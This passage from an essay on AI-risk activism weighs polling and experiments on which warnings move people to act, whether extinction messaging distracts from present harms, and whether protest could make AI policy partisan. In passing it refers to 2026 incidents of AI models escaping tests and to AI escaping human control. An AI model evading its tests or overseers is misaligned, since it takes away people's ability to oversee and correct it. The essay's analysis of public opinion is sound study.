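Forcing people to choose stops them from calling every message persuasive, but it produces only a ranking, which doesn't show how many people each message would move to act. Extinction could come last and still move many. Jobs could come first and move hardly any, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action. They thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme, and one strange message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the whole mental health score. The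 test also took place before the escapes and resignations of 2026, which may have made extinction sound less abstract.

Extinction also came last in a larger British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These appear to be relative scores, not percentages of people willing to act. The American test had no messages about the environment, and jobs might not have come first if it had.

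More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to act. But people who sign a petition at the end of a survey may never do anything else. Social Change Lab had warned in a funding proposal on Manifund that messages which work in experiments might not mobilise people in the real world.

The forum post cites real behaviour to support the trial's findings. A PauseAI protest in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people, while a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes much less time than going to a protest.

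Still, both tests indicate that warning of extinction is a poor way to get the general public to act. That matters less to a group looking for a few hundred committed volunteers than to one that needs majority support.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A message can change what people believe even if it doesn't make them act. Some critics fear that warnings about extinction change beliefs so strongly that they distract people from harms AI already causes. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid thought experiments make a future superhuman AI "a very easy thing to talk about", even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

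*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about AI's present harms. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group.

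The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

This is good news for protesters who also care about bias or jobs, but it has limits. Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and the researchers balanced them only by gender and ideology. They read polished headlines in the style of *The New York Times* that didn't mention protesters. The experiments also can't show effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect where funding, expertise and regulators'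 attention go.

### What an hour's explanation does

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event that introduced AI risk much more fully than a sign can (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

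| Had heard about the subject before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least changed their minds most, as we would expect on either view of protest. Their confidence in their estimates also rose the most, and confident opinions tend to last longer. If a calm hour with a well-prepared speaker can do this, newcomers may be well worth winning over, and a bad introduction could waste the opportunity.

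But these newcomers were very unlike the passer-by. They had chosen to attend an evening talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimates were already about as high as everyone else's when they arrived. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the subject before. The "expert" result comes from two people who lowered their estimates. There was no control group or later survey, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk. The survey asked about prior knowledge only afterwards, so people who were impressed by the talk may have decided that they had known very little.

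### Sincere or extreme

A hunger striker proves that she believes what she says, which a headline or lecture can't do. Defenders of radical tactics argue that a claim of extreme danger needs such proof, because outsiders may doubt a warning if the people giving it don't seem to act on it. The heads of AI companies did not persuade conservatives in the Engagious groups, who might find a person with nothing to sell more believable.

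The opposing argument is that the hunger striker's sacrifice shows only that she believes the claim, not that it is true, since members of doomsday cults make sacrifices too. A passer-by who already associates AI risk with such cults could take her tenth day without food as confirmation. Bashir and colleagues' warning about zealous dedication supports this concern. The passer-by might also accept the danger but decide that worrying about it is for people unlike him, just as some of Vandeweerdt's readers became less willing to call themselves environmentalists.

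The type of sacrifice probably matters. Hunger strikers mostly harm themselves, whereas people who block a door also inconvenience others, even if they risk arrest. A blockade therefore gives passers-by a reason to be annoyed as well as a reason to think the protesters are sincere.

Nobody seems to have tested how people judge such tactics when the cause is AI risk. Most likely, the protester would look sincere and her claim would look extreme. If so, looking sincere may not help her much, because most sceptics' doubts aren't about sincerity. The Americans who rejected the statement on extinction mostly said that other problems were more urgent, that AI couldn't cause extinction, or that it couldn't yet. A longer fast doesn't answer any of these objections, but a sign about the AI model that escaped its test might partly answer the last two.

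## Whether protest makes AI risk a partisan issue

A passer-by who can't judge a protester's argument may still guess which political party she supports. A Republican who decides she is a Democrat then has a reason to doubt her that has nothing to do with AI. If enough people react like this, AI risk, which worries voters in both parties, could become one party's cause, and politicians in the other party would have a reason to block what the protesters want.

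### How an issue becomes partisan

In *Issue Evolution* (1989), the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson studied how race came to divide the American parties. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress were at least as likely as Democrats to support civil rights. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Civil Rights Act, and Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in that year's election, voted against it. Voters noticed, and over the following years many changed their views or their party to match. Carmines and Stimson thought such shifts were rare, because most new issues fade before the parties clearly separate over them.

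John Zaller explained why voters follow party leaders in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people don't study an issue for themselves, so they tend to accept arguments from politicians they already trust and reject arguments from the other side. They can only do this if they hear what the politicians think, so the voters who follow politics most closely divide the most when party leaders disagree and move together when the leaders agree.

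American opinion on climate change followed this pattern. In Gallup's 1997 poll, about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun. That autumn, President Clinton and Vice President Gore campaigned for emissions cuts before the treaty talks in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found little change overall, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought the effects had begun, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

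Later research by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula suggests that Republican voters were reacting mainly to Democrats who championed climate change, since Republican sceptics appeared in the news less often. This should worry AI campaigners, because it means that a cause can lose one party's voters just by having prominent supporters in the other. But these supporters were politicians rather than protesters, and the partisan gap on climate change was already wide in 2008, three years before police arrested more than 1,000 people at the White House for protesting against the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

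### Where the parties' voters stand on AI

Most Americans don't yet connect AI with either party. In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked people which party they agreed with in 12 policy areas. On AI, 22% chose the Democrats, 23% chose the Republicans and 51% chose neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. On the environment and climate, 24% chose neither, and the Democrats led by 14 points.

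There are signs that this is changing. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) and YouGov (2026) report hardly any difference between the parties. The gap is larger in an AI Policy Institute survey described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and larger still in the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) summarises in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans |
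|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% | 78% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The gap on the speed of AI development was 5 points in early summer and 22 points in September. Some of that difference may come from the two pollsters' different samples and wording. But Zaller's theory would also predict a wider gap, because by the second poll Senator Sanders wanted to pause AI development and President Trump had rejected a slowdown, saying that China would gain an advantage. Irreplaceable's walkout can't explain the gap, since AP-NORC finished its interviews more than three weeks before the walkout.

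Most voters in both parties still agree on the question closest to AI risk. About eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, think it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders of the Associated Press. Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about the environment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Democratic and Republican local officials had fairly similar views of AI's effects in 2022 and 2023 but disagreed about regulation, although by 2023 a majority of the Republicans supported it too.

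A protest could therefore make a pause a partisan issue without changing how many people fear AI. A Republican might still believe that AI could escape human control but oppose a pause because he thinks of it as Sanders's idea.

Other partisan gaps seem to depend on who is in power. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024. Two years later, under a president who promotes the industry, Republicans liked the companies more and Democrats liked them much less. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, perhaps only because Trump was president.

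### How protest could divide the parties

Protest could contribute to a partisan split if the attention it draws to AI risk convinces a politician that the issue can win votes. If most of the protesters' allies are on the same side of politics as that politician, journalists may start to describe a pause in AI development as that side's policy. Leaders of the other party may then attack the pause, and their voters may come to oppose it too.

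Something like this may have happened to Just Stop Oil. As ministers linked the group to Labour, Conservative voters became less keen on a ban on new oil and gas licences. But Labour already opposed new licences, so the parties might have fought over them anyway.

The best evidence that a bill's supporters can make AI policy partisan comes from American state legislatures. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff compared two AI bills in Colorado. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on AI in insurance pricing, and insurers and chambers of commerce opposed it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won votes from Republicans, including some vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

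This comparison supports campaigners who would rather send a professor than a coalition of activists. However, the debates about the bills also differed, and the arguments may have mattered more than who made them. The debate about insurance focused on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, while discrimination was only one of several concerns about facial recognition. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on AI in bail decisions stopped talking about racial bias and emphasised transparency instead, and the bill then passed unanimously.

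If so, AI risk has an advantage, because no party has traditionally owned the problem of machines escaping human control. A coalition can lose this advantage by adding other causes. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the October walkout. A few focus on AI, but most are progressive groups such as the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Schools Drop ICE. It quotes only two politicians, Sanders and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, and accuses AI companies of destroying jobs and "wrecking our climate".

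Probably few Republicans read that page, though any who did could easily have guessed the organisers' politics. Someone who walked past the two dozen people outside OpenAI would have seen signs attacking big technology companies, which many conservatives also distrust. The page also quotes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who are not generally seen as progressive activists, on the need for caution.

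Conservative critics of AI also make it harder to dismiss the cause as left-wing. The right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, alongside Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has been among the loudest supporters of state AI regulation, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but still wary of letting the industry develop it without government safeguards. Republican leaders who attacked AI protesters would risk annoying some of their own voters.

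### What politicians and donors have done

Congress has often treated AI as a concern shared by the two parties. Both chambers had set up bipartisan AI groups by 2019, and 99 senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. That September, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI systems for government testing. The White House has been more partisan. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but AI protests were still tiny then, so they are very unlikely to have been the reason.

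The largest political donors have also tried to work with both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political groups in the 2026 elections, with $27.9 million from groups that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules. The biggest network favouring light regulation is Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president. The biggest favouring stricter rules is Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its chief executive. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

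The two networks' most expensive fight was within one party. They spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win.

The November results may still push the parties apart on AI. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost, so it has fewer Republican allies than it had hoped for. In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of Public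 First's Republicans would probably have lost whatever their position on AI.

Some groups want AI to become a partisan issue. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, try to make the AI industry's money a political liability and to make Democrats the party that opposes the industry. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes a $4 million advertising campaign that used AI as an issue against Republicans in swing House seats.

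Democrats who may run for president in 2028 are also talking about technology much more. Mills and Curi cite an analysis of 21 of them, which found that their posts about technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October. Their press releases concentrated on data centres and banning phones in schools. A nonprofit that campaigns for regulation commissioned the analysis, but the increase is large enough that it is probably real. These politicians could make AI a partisan issue without mentioning extinction or the people protesting about it.

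Ordinary voters did not consistently follow them. Gage reports that local voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states in November, and describes the issue as one that unites populists on the left and right. Local opposition to data centres is the largest AI protest movement in the country, and it has not yet turned Republican voters against it.

### Whether a party split would be so bad

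Some campaigners might accept a partisan split if it got a law passed. In 2022, Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. Agreement between voters of both parties can achieve much less. Time reports a poll in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach to AI over a race to build it first, and a later Fox News poll, in December 2025, found that eight in ten voters wanted careful development. AI companies kept racing, perhaps because politicians saw little to gain from a position that hardly anyone opposed. If the parties disagreed, voters would at least have a reason to choose between candidates based on AI.

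But laws passed by only one party are easier to undo. Republicans cut back much of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act's support for clean energy in 2025, after winning control of the government. A pause on AI development passed by one party would have the same weakness, and companies could wait for the next election.

Neither party looks likely to be able to act alone in Washington before 2029, either. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Approving a treaty also takes two-thirds of the Senate. A party split would therefore most hurt campaigners who want an international halt, as many AI protesters do. It matters less to those who want state laws. New York, which Democrats control, is the only state so far to pass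 a moratorium on data centres.

### What would show that protest was the cause

No experiment seems to have tested whether a protest, or support from one party, makes AI risk a partisan issue. In the closest one, by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. The chatbot's arguments changed people's minds 28% less if a short message had warned them that it was biased against their party. If people react to protesters in the same way, a partisan label would make the protesters' arguments less persuasive, but still somewhat persuasive. However, people may find it easier to distrust a chatbot than a hunger striker.

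Research on other subjects suggests that party cues could affect support for a pause. Ma and Miles (2025) told Americans where the parties stood on an imaginary trade agreement. People were less likely to support it if their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. The registered experiment *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, which ran from August to November 2026, asked people to think about different parts of their identity before giving their views on AI policy. It could show how existing divisions affect opinion, but it doesn't test the effect of protest.

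A better test would give four groups of people the same description of a pause on advanced AI. The first group would read nothing else, the second would also read that Sanders supports the pause, the third would read about a blockade by protesters demanding one, and the fourth would read about both. The table shows one possible set of results.

| What people read | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
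|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal only | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Sanders supports it | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| Protesters blocked a door to demand it | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| Both | 70% | 45% | 25 |

In this invented case, the blockade divides the parties a little by itself but doesn't divide them further once people know Sanders is involved. If the gap in the last row were 40 points, protest would be widening the division. Researchers could also vary who the protesters were, for example by comparing the Women's March with a group of churches and veterans.

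The experiment would miss any effect protesters have on politicians. If Sanders took up the pause because of a protest, the protest would have helped cause the 25-point gap. To find out, researchers would need to ask politicians and their staff why they acted, and check whether Republican leaders started attacking a pause before or after protesters became well known.

Comparing countries would also help separate the effect of protest from that of party leaders. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that left-wing and right-wing people supported AI regulation about equally. This result combines the countries, so it could hide a division in the United States. Researchers could repeat the survey and analyse each country separately. PauseAI held its largest rally in London, so if Americans divided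 over AI and the British did not, party leaders would be a more likely cause than protest.
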